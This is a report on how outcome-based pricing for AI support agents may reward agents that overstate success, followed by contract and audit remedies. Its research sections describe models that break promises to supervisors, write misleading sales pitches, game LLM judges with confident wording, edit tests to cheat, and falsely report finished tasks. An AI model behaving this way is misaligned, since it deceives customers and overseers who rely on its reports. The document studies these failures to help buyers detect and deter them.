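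Suppose the shop's vendor gives its agent one point for every conversation that ends without a request for a human. When a refund fails, a false assurance ends the conversation 90% of the time and an honest admission ends it 40% of the time. The false assurance earns 0.9 points on average and the admission 0.4, so training favours the falsehood. The vendor could check messages against the payment records and deduct points for false ones. With *d* as the chance of catching a false message and *k* as the deduction, honesty scores higher only if

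0.9 − dk < 0.4

If the vendor catches 10% of false messages, it has to deduct more than five points for each.

The agent would learn the same thing at 50 cents a resolution as at $2, because its score depends on the definition of success and not on the fee. A higher fee matters only because it gives the vendor more reason to invest in the training. In the month described earlier, 2,000 of the shop's 7,000 billed conversations were failures, so about 29% of the examples marked as good would have taught the agent the wrong thing.

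*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adapt to what they believe a grader rewards. The researchers used copies saved early and late in a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained each copy further on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task while its leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the model had no example of behaviour to imitate.

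The models then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. The late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. The early copy broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

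In tests of coding style, the grader's influence generally grew during training, but the models' responses changed comparatively little when the documents pitted users against OpenAI's leadership, so the late copy had not simply become more suggestible. However, the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and safety training might have reduced the effect. A commercial agent with the same habit would be honest where it expected its honesty to be checked, but a vendor that scored it on closed conversations would give it reason to expect a check on whether it closed them instead.

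### Training on what sells

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to training on revenue. They had two small open-weight models, from the Llama and Qwen families, write pairs of sales pitches for real electronics products. An OpenAI model played twenty customers who chose between the pitches, and El and Zou trained the two small models on the winning pitches. A second method also trained them to predict the customers' comments. Another language model then checked new pitches for claims that the product description didn't support.

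| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | n/a | 2.28% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | n/a | 0.91% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase in Llama's rate from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. One trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

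Misrepresentation rose under both methods, even though El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. Qwen's sales barely rose even though it misrepresented products more often, so it is unclear whether the false claims increased sales. The experiment is fair evidence that training on sales can make a model less honest, but weak evidence that the effect is large.

Training on users' approval has contributed to a more visible problem in a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because of its sycophancy: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The following month, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had helped to weaken the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI charged ChatGPT's paying users mostly by subscription,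 so a firm doesn't need outcome fees to train a model towards what pleases customers. OpenAI did not say that revenue had motivated the change.

### Judges that reward confident wording

Developers often use an LLM judge to score work that simple rules can't, and a model can raise its score by describing its work favourably. This happened in the training of *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that simulates the websites, command lines and other software that agents use. An LLM judge rated each simulated response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality and consistency. The model learned to raise its scores by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions, neither of which made the simulation more accurate.

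The developers responded by basing part of the reward on automatic right-or-wrong checks, which praise could not influence. They also had the judge require exact matches wherever a response had only one correct form. Both measures depend on knowing the right answer, so they would help little in judging a market analysis.

A simulator that adds false assurances could also mislead any agent that practises in it. If the simulator reports success after a command that would have failed on a real computer, the agent has no reason to look for the failure.

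*OPD Before RL* (2026) found a similar problem with a model's claims about its own answers. The researchers trained the model using scores from a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it included a derivation. As training went on, the model increasingly claimed to have met the criteria when the derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still give those answers high scores. The researchers then regraded the suspicious answers, requiring the judge to quote the text that met each criterion. An answer lost credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

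Confident wording doesn't fool every judge. Yang and colleagues cite tests in which persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. But a judge has more reason to believe an agent that has done much of the job, so confident claims are a greater risk in billing than in those tests, because a failed conversation can still contain a good deal of real work.

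If a vendor used the same judge to train its agent and to decide what to bill, the agent would get steadily better at getting the judge to approve its work. The approval rate would rise, and the vendor could easily mistake this for an improvement in the service.

### What Intercom trains and tests for

Pricing and model training can be closely connected, as they are at Intercom. In March 2026, the company replaced the outside models that had written most of Fin's answers with Apex 1.0, its own model, trained from an open-weight base. VentureBeat described Intercom's reinforcement learning as "grounded in real resolution outcomes". Customers continued to pay $0.99 for each resolution.

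The company, now called Fin, had earlier announced that its agent would learn "from every successful resolution", beginning with the models that find and rank help articles. It did not specify whether a customer's silence would count as success, but it described learning from moments when Fin resolves an issue "clearly and completely", which suggests a stricter standard than the one it uses for billing. VentureBeat likewise reported that the training taught Apex to distinguish cases where the problem was solved from those where the customer was still frustrated.

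Intercom also uses the resolution rate to choose between models. According to an OpenAI customer story, Intercom ran live tests comparing resolution rates and customer satisfaction under GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Anthropic reports that Intercom tests every change to Fin against the version already in use, looking at accuracy and response quality as well as the resolution rate.

Even small gains in resolution rate are worth pursuing. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, Fin was resolving almost two million issues a week. At its average resolution rate of 67%, one more percentage point would bring in about $1.5 million a year at the list price. In Intercom's benchmarks, Apex scored two points higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and one large gaming company's rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight.

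Live tests on this scale can detect very small effects. If a vendor tries two versions of its agent on a million conversations each, chance typically shifts the difference between their resolution rates by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The vendor could reliably detect a quarter-point increase from a change in wording, but might not know whether the new wording solves more problems or discourages more complaints. It could therefore adopt wording that discourages complaints without anyone intending to.

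Vendors can also tune when the agent offers a human. Fin uses a separate model to choose whether the agent continues, offers a human or hands the customer over, with a claimed accuracy of more than 98%. At 98%, the shop's 10,000 conversations would include 200 wrong decisions. If all 200 kept the customer with the agent, a vendor charging $1 could earn up to $200 more. Another Fin model classifies customers' feedback and identifies when a conversation has ended, so the vendor's own software makes several decisions that can affect the bill.

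In Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, Intercom warns that other vendors have an "inherent conflict of interest" when their AI grades its own conversations, especially if the grade affects the bill.

Intercom's advertising for the next version, Apex 2.0, gives some reason for confidence. The company says that Apex 2.0 has 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the first version and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented facts), and that it asks for clarification instead of guessing. Confirmed resolutions exclude customers who went silent, so they are harder to inflate than the total Intercom bills for. These are the company's own figures, but they show that a vendor can promote its models on a stricter measure than the one it charges for.

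### Overclaiming without outcome fees

The best argument against a strong pricing effect is that agents overstate success even when nobody pays by the outcome. Smyth and colleagues found misleading reports from all 12 general-purpose models they tested. The commercial models are sold mainly by the token or by subscription, and anyone can run the open-weight ones without paying the developer. By the researchers' count, the open-weight models produced misleading reports in 183 of 244 incomplete reviews (75%) and the commercial models in 439 of 530 (83%).

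That eight-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of price, because the two groups used different software and one commercial model refused most of the jobs. Open-weight developers also have commercial motives, and many sell access to their own models. But if outcome fees were the main cause of overclaiming, it should be rare in all 12 models, and it isn't.

Greenblatt offers another explanation in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), based on extensive work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large jobs that were hard to check, the models often left parts undone and reported that they had finished. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers, got errors showing that it had failed, and reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt asked the models whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually answered straight away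 that they hadn't.

Greenblatt thinks these models pursue "apparent success", mainly because of how developers grade hard-to-check work in training. A model may score better if it skips the part most likely to go visibly wrong and doesn't say so. The evidence is one researcher's experience on unusually difficult jobs, and the explanation is partly a guess about how Anthropic trains its models. But the explanation fits the experiments with judges, and it could apply even if the developer earns nothing from the false report.

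Pricing could still affect whether a vendor fixes the problem. Suppose the shop's vendor develops an agent that reports when it has failed. Half of the 2,000 customers who used to leave without replying now ask for a human. The agent still solves 5,000 problems, but the resolution rate falls from 70% to 60% and the vendor's monthly revenue falls by $1,000. A vendor that chose versions by resolution rate would reject the new version. If the vendor charged by the token, the change would have little direct effect on its revenue, and a manager who looked at customer satisfaction might well approve it.

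AI companies respond to failures that customers notice. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged complaints about lazy models and said it was working on fixes. A director at the chip company AMD examined almost 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the agent had stopped thinking deeply. Anthropic later explained the faults behind the decline. Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to fix problems that are easy to notice and measure, but doubts it will be enough to fix the rest. An outcome fee that treats a customer's silence as success would widen this gap, because the vendor would earn money from failures that customers don't report. No vendor is known to have shelved a more honest agent for this reason, though such a decision would rarely become public.

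### When the firm that trains the model also collects the fee

Before Intercom trained its own answering model, Apex, Fin's answers came mainly from models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. Intercom could choose between those models and write their instructions, but the developers decided how to train them and charged for tokens whether or not Intercom could bill for the conversation. Intercom's definition of a resolution mattered to only one of their many customers. With Apex, the same conversations could supply both Intercom's revenue and its training data. A model trained on conversations wrongly counted as successes could then produce more of them, which would go into training the next version.

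The effect could spread further if a developer of general-purpose models did this, and OpenAI is already experimenting with outcome-based prices. Højmark and colleagues also tested an open-weight OpenAI model that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, and which had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In conflicts over coding style, the original model shifted its choices towards a style by an average of 33 percentage points when it learned that the grader preferred it. The cheating model shifted by 86 points, although its training had involved no such preferences. In the same comparison on another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from only 2 to 15 points. A habit learned from one kind of work can evidently affect another, but how strongly seems to depend on the model.

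A firm in this position also has the best chance of preventing the problem, because it can train the model to admit failure, while a vendor that rents someone else's model can only instruct it to. Whether training makes the agent more honest depends on which conversations the firm counts as successes, and the firm can use a stricter standard in training than in its contracts.

### Testing the price itself

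El and Zou varied how they trained their models, and Højmark and colleagues varied what a model believed about its grader. Neither study kept the starting model the same and varied only the pricing rule, so neither can show how much difference the pricing rule makes.

A direct test could train several copies of one model on the same simulated support conversations, with a payment database recording what the agent did. Each copy's score would equal the vendor's profit under a different price.

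| Price | Vendor's income in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Per token | A charge for all text processed |
| Per seat | A fixed monthly fee |
| Per outcome, silence counts | $1 when the customer doesn't ask for a human |
| Per outcome, records must agree | $1 when the database confirms the solution |

All four copies would also pay for their computing, so a copy that earned a fixed fee whatever it did would learn to produce as little output as possible. To prevent this, the simulation would need buyers who renew or cancel based on what they can see.

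After training, the researchers would give every copy the same tasks with a broken payment system and count how often it claimed that a refund had gone through. Because the tasks would be impossible, a more capable copy couldn't look more honest just by failing less often. The researchers would need about 375 conversations per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false claims from 36% to 46%, where 36% is the rate Advani found among failed customer-service conversations. They would also have to repeat the training several times under each price, since two runs with identical rules can produce different behavior.

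If the copy paid when silence counted as success made more false claims than the copy paid only for confirmed successes, the difference would come from the definition of success. If all four copies overclaimed equally often, the cause would probably be the original model's training. A second experiment could test the effect of tuning and selection by leaving the model unchanged and asking engineers to write the most profitable instructions under each price.

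Telling an agent how its vendor charges would be easier but less reliable. Højmark and colleagues kept the grader's preferences out of the prompt partly because a capable model may detect that it is being tested and match its behaviour to what the evaluator appears to want.

If a vendor randomly assigned buyers to different pricing models but gave them all the same agent, the trial would find no effect even if outcome fees had shaped the agent's training, because its reports would be the same whatever each buyer paid. HubSpot switched from charging per conversation to charging per resolution in April 2026, which allows a rougher comparison. Someone with access to its logs could check whether false claims became more common afterwards, but would have to separate the effect of the new pricing from that of any changes to the AI model over the same months.

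## Which contract terms and checks reduce the incentive?

Outcome fees reward overstated success mainly because the vendor's own software often supplies the evidence for the bill. A buyer can reduce this incentive by demanding better evidence or by tying less of the payment to reported outcomes.

### Billing on the buyer's own records

The most direct change is for the buyer to pay only when a system it runs records the result. The shop would owe the vendor a dollar only after the shop's payment system confirmed a refund, whatever the agent had told the customer. The vendor would then have earned nothing from the agent's false promise to the woman with the boots.

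Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* describes a hypothetical finance agent whose vendor earns $1.25 for each invoice the agent processes without human help. An invoice counts only if the agent posts it correctly in the buyer's accounting system, the right people have approved it, and nobody reverses it for cause within an agreed period.

Such a contract costs more to set up, because the two companies have to connect their systems and agree on which entries count. The vendor also takes on the risk that the buyer's system will go down, or that the buyer will reverse good invoices to avoid the fee. The second risk is presumably why the example counts only reversals for cause.

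A more serious weakness is that the agent often has permission to change the record. If the vendor earns a dollar for every refund, it earns that dollar even when the agent sends $150 to a customer who isn't owed it, and the shop loses the $150. The contract therefore has to define who is entitled to a refund, and someone has to check that refunds meet that definition.

A passed test can be just as misleading. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent said the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. A contract that paid for passed tests would have paid for this plugin even though it didn't work.

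Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest sales volume as a measure for marketing jobs. Sales are hard to fake, but an agent might raise them by misdescribing the product, and the agent's buyer would find out only from returns and complaints. Other work leaves no record. If a customer asks whether a pair of boots is waterproof, nothing changes in a shop's systems whether the answer is right or wrong.

### A judge the vendor doesn't control

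When no record shows whether the work succeeded, someone has to judge it, and a field experiment in India shows how much it matters who pays that person. Industrial plants in Gujarat chose and paid the outside auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true emissions were typically higher.

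According to 3ie, which supports impact evaluations, the experiment put 233 of 473 plants under new rules. Officials randomly assigned auditors to those plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the reports, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, but it changed several things at once and can't show how much each contributed. A buyer who copied only the independent appointment, without the rechecks, might get a smaller improvement.

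AI vendors that use LLM judges are in much the same position as the Gujarat plants, since they choose and run the model that approves their fees. Letting the buyer run the judge would reverse the bias, because the buyer saves money whenever the judge rejects a real success. A third party paid a flat fee doesn't gain from either verdict, but both sides have to pay for it and let it see customers' conversations. Independence also doesn't help a judge detect that the agent lied about a refund if the judge sees only the text of the conversation.

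### Automated checking

A judge that can read the agent's records does considerably better. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in an agent's report, compares each with the log of the work that preceded it, labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, and cites its evidence.

The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims that people had already labelled. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged as unfaithful, 90.93% were (its precision), and it found 86.98% of all the unfaithful ones (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

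F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful claims, for an average (macro-F1) of 93.06%. The baseline used the same model and records with a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims. Its macro-F1 was 80.42%, and it found only 59.71% of the unfaithful claims.

FaithDetector needs the complete report and the log of the conversation and tool use behind it, so a buyer who receives only a closing message can't use it. The detector may also do worse on a company's private work, because its test drew on public coding projects and left out claims that people could not settle from the records.

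False alarms make up a larger share of a detector's alarms when unfaithful claims are rare. FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.24% of faithful claims in a test where the published rates imply that about a fifth of claims were unfaithful. If only 20 claims in 1,000 were unfaithful and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would correctly flag about 17 claims and wrongly flag about 22, so more than half of its alarms would be mistaken.

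If a buyer refused to pay for any report with a flagged claim, a report with six accurate claims would still have about a 13% chance of going unpaid, assuming the detector's errors are independent. The vendor could avoid this by training its agent to claim less. The report "I have worked on the issue" contains almost nothing to flag, but it is less useful than one that lists six changes, one of them incorrectly. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding the absence of false claims encourages agents to leave things out, and propose testing evaluators on overstated, faithful and overly cautious reports of the same work.

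They also warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. A vendor paid according to the detector's verdicts would have a further reason to train against it. If the vendor also keeps the logs, it could change what they record.

These problems are easier to manage if an alarm triggers an inspection and a person then decides on payment. Yang and colleagues also say that such checks should "support review rather than replace it". The buyer should also have people inspect a random selection of unflagged reports. Otherwise, if alarms fall, the buyer can't tell whether the agent has become more honest or has learned to get past the detector.

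### Inspecting only when a cheap signal calls for it

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies adaptive contracts, which are meant to stop a vendor from secretly using a cheaper model. The buyer sees a cheap first signal about a job and then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection. The contract fixes in advance which signals lead to an inspection and what the vendor earns in each case.

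Inspection can cost more than it is worth. In one example, good work is worth $2 to the buyer and costs the vendor $1, which leaves a gain of $1. But the buyer can only tell good work from bad by paying another $1 for an inspection. The buyer ends up with nothing, whether it inspects and pays for good work or settles for bad work.

A cheap first check helps the buyer if it carries some information about the model. Saig and colleagues designed a contract using data on three OpenAI models' answers to general questions. The first check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4. Under the best contract, the buyer paid three cents for a long answer without inspecting it. The buyer inspected every short answer and paid 47 cents if the comparison was favourable. Assuming an answer that compared favourably was worth $2,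 the buyer gained an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without the two-step check.

The odd preference for short answers comes from the data, in which the cheap GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than the expensive GPT-4o. A vendor could easily change the length of its answers, which might make the signal useless. The contract is safe against the models as they behaved in the data, but a buyer would do better with a first signal that is harder to manipulate.

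Coding tests are a better candidate. In data on six OpenAI models fixing software bugs, the best design ran three tests first and 17 more when the contract called for them. When tests were cheap, the best policy was for the buyer to inspect work that had passed every initial test. When tests cost more, it was to inspect only work that had failed every one, and at still higher prices it was not to inspect at all. Inspecting only failures probably saves money because a good model seldom fails every test. But it would work poorly against a vendor that can fake a pass, because the buyer wouldn't recheck work that passed.

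### Random audits

Random audits are cheaper still, and in theory they can cost almost nothing. Suppose proper work costs the vendor $1 more than faking it, and a $2.50 inspection always reveals which the vendor did. The buyer could inspect every job and pay $1 for each pass, inspect 10% of jobs and pay $10 for each pass, or inspect 1% and pay $100. The vendor earns the same on average for proper work, while the buyer's inspection cost per job falls from $2.50 to 25 cents and then to 2.5 cents.

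Saig and colleagues show that this has no natural stopping point and leads to absurd contracts. No vendor would do a thousand jobs for one chance at $1,000. They avoid this problem by requiring that an inspection never increase the payment. The vendor then receives its normal fee and loses some or all of it if an inspection goes badly.

That is closer to how a real audit works, but it rules out penalties larger than the fee, which a vendor might refuse anyway. The buyer therefore needs another way to deter overstatement while checking only a small sample.

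Buyers can apply a sample's error rate to the whole bill, as UK officials did in the Work Programme. If the shop's contract did not count silence as success and its vendor still billed for the 2,000 silent failures, the shop could spend $175 on 70 reviews and recover about $2,000 of the $7,000 bill. That estimate would have a margin of error of about $740 either way, so the contract should specify the sample size and who settles disputes. Adding a modest surcharge to the refund would make the vendor lose money by overbilling, instead of only returning the excess.

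To draw a sample, the buyer needs a list of what it paid for. In May, Zendesk (2026) added one to its dashboard. The list shows the ticket number, type of automation and time of each billed resolution from 4 March 2026 onwards, and keeps the data for up to two years. A resolution with no ticket shows "N/A", so the buyer can't easily look up what it paid for. This may happen often if the buyer has switched off tickets for AI conversations.

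Saig and colleagues also consider a buyer who can't commit to an inspection rate. The vendor will believe this buyer's threat of random inspection only if the buyer loses nothing by carrying it out. A practical way to commit is to hire an outside auditor for a fixed number of checks a month.

### Reopening windows and clawbacks

A reopening window delays the final decision on whether a problem was solved and cancels the fee if the customer comes back with the same problem. Its value depends on its length and on which contacts it covers. Of the shop's 2,000 silent failures, suppose 600 customers return within three days and another 600 return after that but within 30 days, by chat, email or telephone. A window covering all three channels would cancel $600 of false charges if it lasted three days and $1,200 if it lasted 30. Neither would recover the $800 charged for customers who never return.

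Longer windows create disputes, because a customer who writes three weeks later may have a new problem. Someone has to decide whether the two contacts are about the same problem, and the vendor usually can't see the shop's telephone records. The vendor also gains if customers find it hard to complain before the window closes.

Many contracts let the vendor keep the money in the meantime and refund it later, an arrangement called a clawback. This works only if the vendor can and will pay. Air AI sold small businesses a "conversational AI" product that it said could replace customer service staff, and promised refunds to buyers who earned too little from it. In August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company rarely honoured the guarantee and that some buyers lost as much as $250,000. The FTC's later proposed settlement carries an $18 million judgment, but the operators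 will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.

A holdback avoids this risk. If the shop withholds 20% of its $7,000 monthly bill until the 30-day window closes, it keeps $1,400, enough to cover the $1,200 of charges that returning customers would cancel. The vendor waits longer for its money, so it will probably want a higher price. Small vendors, whose refunds are the least secure, will also find the wait hardest to finance.

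### Part-fixed, part-outcome fees

A buyer can also reduce how much the vendor earns from each recorded success. Instead of paying a dollar a resolution, the shop could pay $3,500 a month plus 50 cents a resolution. The bill would still be $7,000, but the vendor would earn $1,000 from the silent failures instead of $2,000. If the vendor hid the link to a human and 500 more customers gave up as a result, it would earn an extra $250 instead of $500.

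Unfortunately, the reward for solving 500 more problems falls by the same amount. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) shows that this can have an abrupt effect when an agent chooses both its model and its effort. If the agent earns a share of the outcome, its best choice switches from one model to another at a threshold share.

For example, a better model might cost the shop's vendor six cents more per conversation and solve ten more problems in every hundred. Using it for 100 conversations would cost an extra $6, so the vendor would gain only if it earned more than 60 cents per success. It would use the better model at a dollar per success but go back to the cheaper one at 50 cents. The lower fee would then reduce false billing, but the vendor would also solve fewer problems.

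Fees that rise in steps can create a stronger incentive to cheat than a plain outcome fee. Another of Deloitte's hypothetical contracts pays nothing if the agent resolves fewer than 60% of eligible requests in a month, $12,000 from 60%, $15,000 from 70% and $18,000 from 80%. If there are 1,000 eligible requests, the 600th success earns the vendor $12,000.

The vendor could reach that step without inventing any successes, because the contract excludes requests that lack required data or fall outside its scope. If the agent resolves 590 of 1,000 requests, the rate is 59% and the vendor earns nothing. If the vendor reclassifies 17 of the failures as out of scope, the rate becomes 590 out of 983, just over 60%, and the vendor earns $12,000. US job-training centres had the same opportunity when they chose which trainees to record as leavers. A fee that rises smoothly with the rate removes the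 jump in payment. The buyer should also decide which requests are eligible before anyone knows their outcomes.

### Contracts that a buyer can leave at any time

Even an honest count of successes may not ensure good work, because most buyers of AI services can leave at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows how this freedom to leave can make a cheaper model more profitable for the provider than the one the buyer wanted.

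On a coding benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded with probability 0.61 at a cost of 27.03 per attempt, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded with probability 0.50 at a cost of 8.05. Suppose a buyer pays per success and stops after the first one, as someone with a single bug to fix would. Opus needs an average of 1.64 attempts, which cost the vendor 44.3, while Sonnet needs an average of two, which cost 16.1. The vendor collects one fee whichever model it uses, so it earns 28.2 more with Sonnet, and raising the fee doesn't change that difference.

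This doesn't hurt the buyer if failed attempts cost it nothing and it can recognise a real success, because the cheaper model then gives it the same result in the end. It does hurt the buyer if failures waste its time or the check is sometimes wrong. If a test wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts, about 3.1% of accepted results would be false with Opus and 4.8% with Sonnet.

Economists' standard contract for a fixed number of tasks also fails. Under it, the buyer pays a large sum only if every task succeeds. A buyer who leaves after the first failure would owe nothing, so the vendor would have no reason to pay for the better model.

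Velasevic and colleagues' solution is to keep a running score of which model the results resemble. The score *M* is a likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of the results so far under the cheaper model divided by their probability under the promised one. After *s* successes and *f* failures,

M = (0.50/0.61)^s × (0.50/0.39)^f

Each success lowers the score *M*, and each failure raises it. When the buyer leaves, the vendor receives a fixed sum *B* if *M* is 1 or less, and nothing otherwise. The vendor is therefore paid after six successes in ten attempts, which give a score of 0.82, but not after five, which give 1.28. Whenever the buyer chooses to stop, the better model is more likely to have earned the payment. If *B* is large enough, that advantage covers the better model's extra cost.

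The required payment, *B*, can be very large. If the buyer stops at the first success, the vendor earns *B* only when the first attempt succeeds, because a failure followed by a success gives a score of 1.05. Opus therefore earns the payment 61% of the time and Sonnet 50%. That 11-point advantage must offset an extra cost of 28.2, so *B* must be at least 28.2 ÷ 0.11, or about 256. This is almost six times what it costs Opus to produce a success, and *B* may have to be even larger if the buyer leaves in other ways.

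An honest vendor would also go unpaid 39% of the time in this case. A higher cutoff reduces that risk. For example, if the contract pays whenever *M* is 20 or less, an honest vendor goes unpaid at most 5% of the time. But a vendor using the cheaper model would also be paid more often, so *B* has to rise again.

A buyer that doesn't know the models' success rates can use a version that needs only a promised level of quality. The score rises whenever a result falls below that level, much as the token audit's score rises when a provider reports too many tokens. The researchers also tried a contract for Claude Sonnet 4.5 designed to deter only the use of Sonnet 3.7. It also deterred the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard, but they show that such a contract won't always do this.

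The contract requires a buyer with enough bargaining power to impose it and a record of successes and failures that both sides can trust. If the vendor keeps that record, relabelling one failure in ten attempts as a success can move the score from 1.28 to 0.82 and earn the vendor all of *B*. Anytime contracts can discourage a vendor from using a worse model, but they make a false success far more valuable unless someone other than the vendor keeps the record.

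### What regulators and accountants add

Consumer law mostly covers what a vendor says in its advertising. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general content. The final order requires Workado to have and keep reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and to notify customers. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $53,088, but that penalty doesn't apply to the conduct that led to the order.

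The Air AI case is closer to the market for agents. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that it might be the first consumer-protection case over the marketing of agentic AI or claims about replacing employees, and counted 12 FTC cases over deceptive AI claims since 2024. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for allegedly misrepresenting an AI marketing service to customers.

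These cases would worry a vendor that advertises that its agent "resolves 70% of enquiries" while counting people who gave up as resolved. They are less help to a buyer with an inflated bill, because if the contract states that silence counts as success, the vendor has disclosed the rule and the charge may be lawful.

*A view from DC*, by Zweifel-Keegan, reports FTC chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that companies answer for what their agents do and that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task and within what limits. A proposed policy statement from July, described by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), would treat secretly steering a model away from a correct answer as possible deception. That might cover a vendor that tuned its agent to reassure customers whose problems it hadn't solved. But the FTC's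 priorities can change quickly. Under Ferguson, the agency withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews.

Accounting rules affect vendors more routinely, because they determine when an outcome fee counts as revenue. Under the US standard, ASC 606, a vendor can often record the fee as each success occurs. Deloitte advises that such a contract define success in clear, objective and measurable terms. If the fee depends on the success rate over a year, the vendor has to estimate the fee in advance and record only an amount that it probably won't have to reverse.

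The rules encourage precise definitions, which help buyers, but a definition such as "no reply within 72 hours" can be clear, objective and measurable and still be a bad one. The rules may also make vendors reluctant to accept long reopening windows or annual targets, because these make revenue less certain.

Vendors still face pressure to record successes when customers pay in advance. In one of Deloitte's examples, a customer prepays $5 million for 250,000 resolved refund cases. The vendor has the cash, but it can record revenue only as it resolves cases, at $20 each. A vendor that needs to meet a quarterly revenue target could therefore gain from counting a doubtful case as resolved.

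### Terms to settle before signing

Durr, the analyst quoted by TechTarget, advises buyers to get the definition of success in writing and to check how the pricing applies to four real cases: one that the agent handles fully, one it hands over immediately, one it hands over after diagnosing the problem, and one it completes with an employee's approval. Buyers should also check a fifth case, in which the customer gives up. The table lists the other points to agree on and what can go wrong without them.

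| Term | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Which record triggers the fee, and who can change it | The buyer pays for a refund that its payment system rejected |
| Who chooses and pays the judge, and which logs it can read | The judge believes a confident closing message, or favours whoever pays for it |
| A list of every billed event, with access to the full log | The buyer can't audit the bill, and tools such as FaithDetector have nothing to check |
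| The size of the audit sample, how errors in it affect the whole bill, and the penalty | A vendor caught overbilling returns only the few charges the buyer found |
| How long the reopening window lasts and which channels it covers | A customer returns in a new chat and the buyer pays twice |
| How much the buyer holds back until the window closes | The vendor owes a refund but has no money |
| Which requests are eligible, and any steps in the fee | The vendor reclassifies a few failures and reaches a higher payment |
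| Minimum and platform fees | A low price per resolution hides a fixed charge that the buyer owes even if the agent fails |
| Notice of changes to the model or the definition of success | The reported success rate rises although the agent solves no more problems |

A small shop that pays the list price probably can't negotiate most of these terms. It can still count how many customers call about a problem the agent supposedly solved, and read ten randomly chosen billed conversations each month. If the results are bad, the shop can leave, unless it signed up for a year to get a discount.
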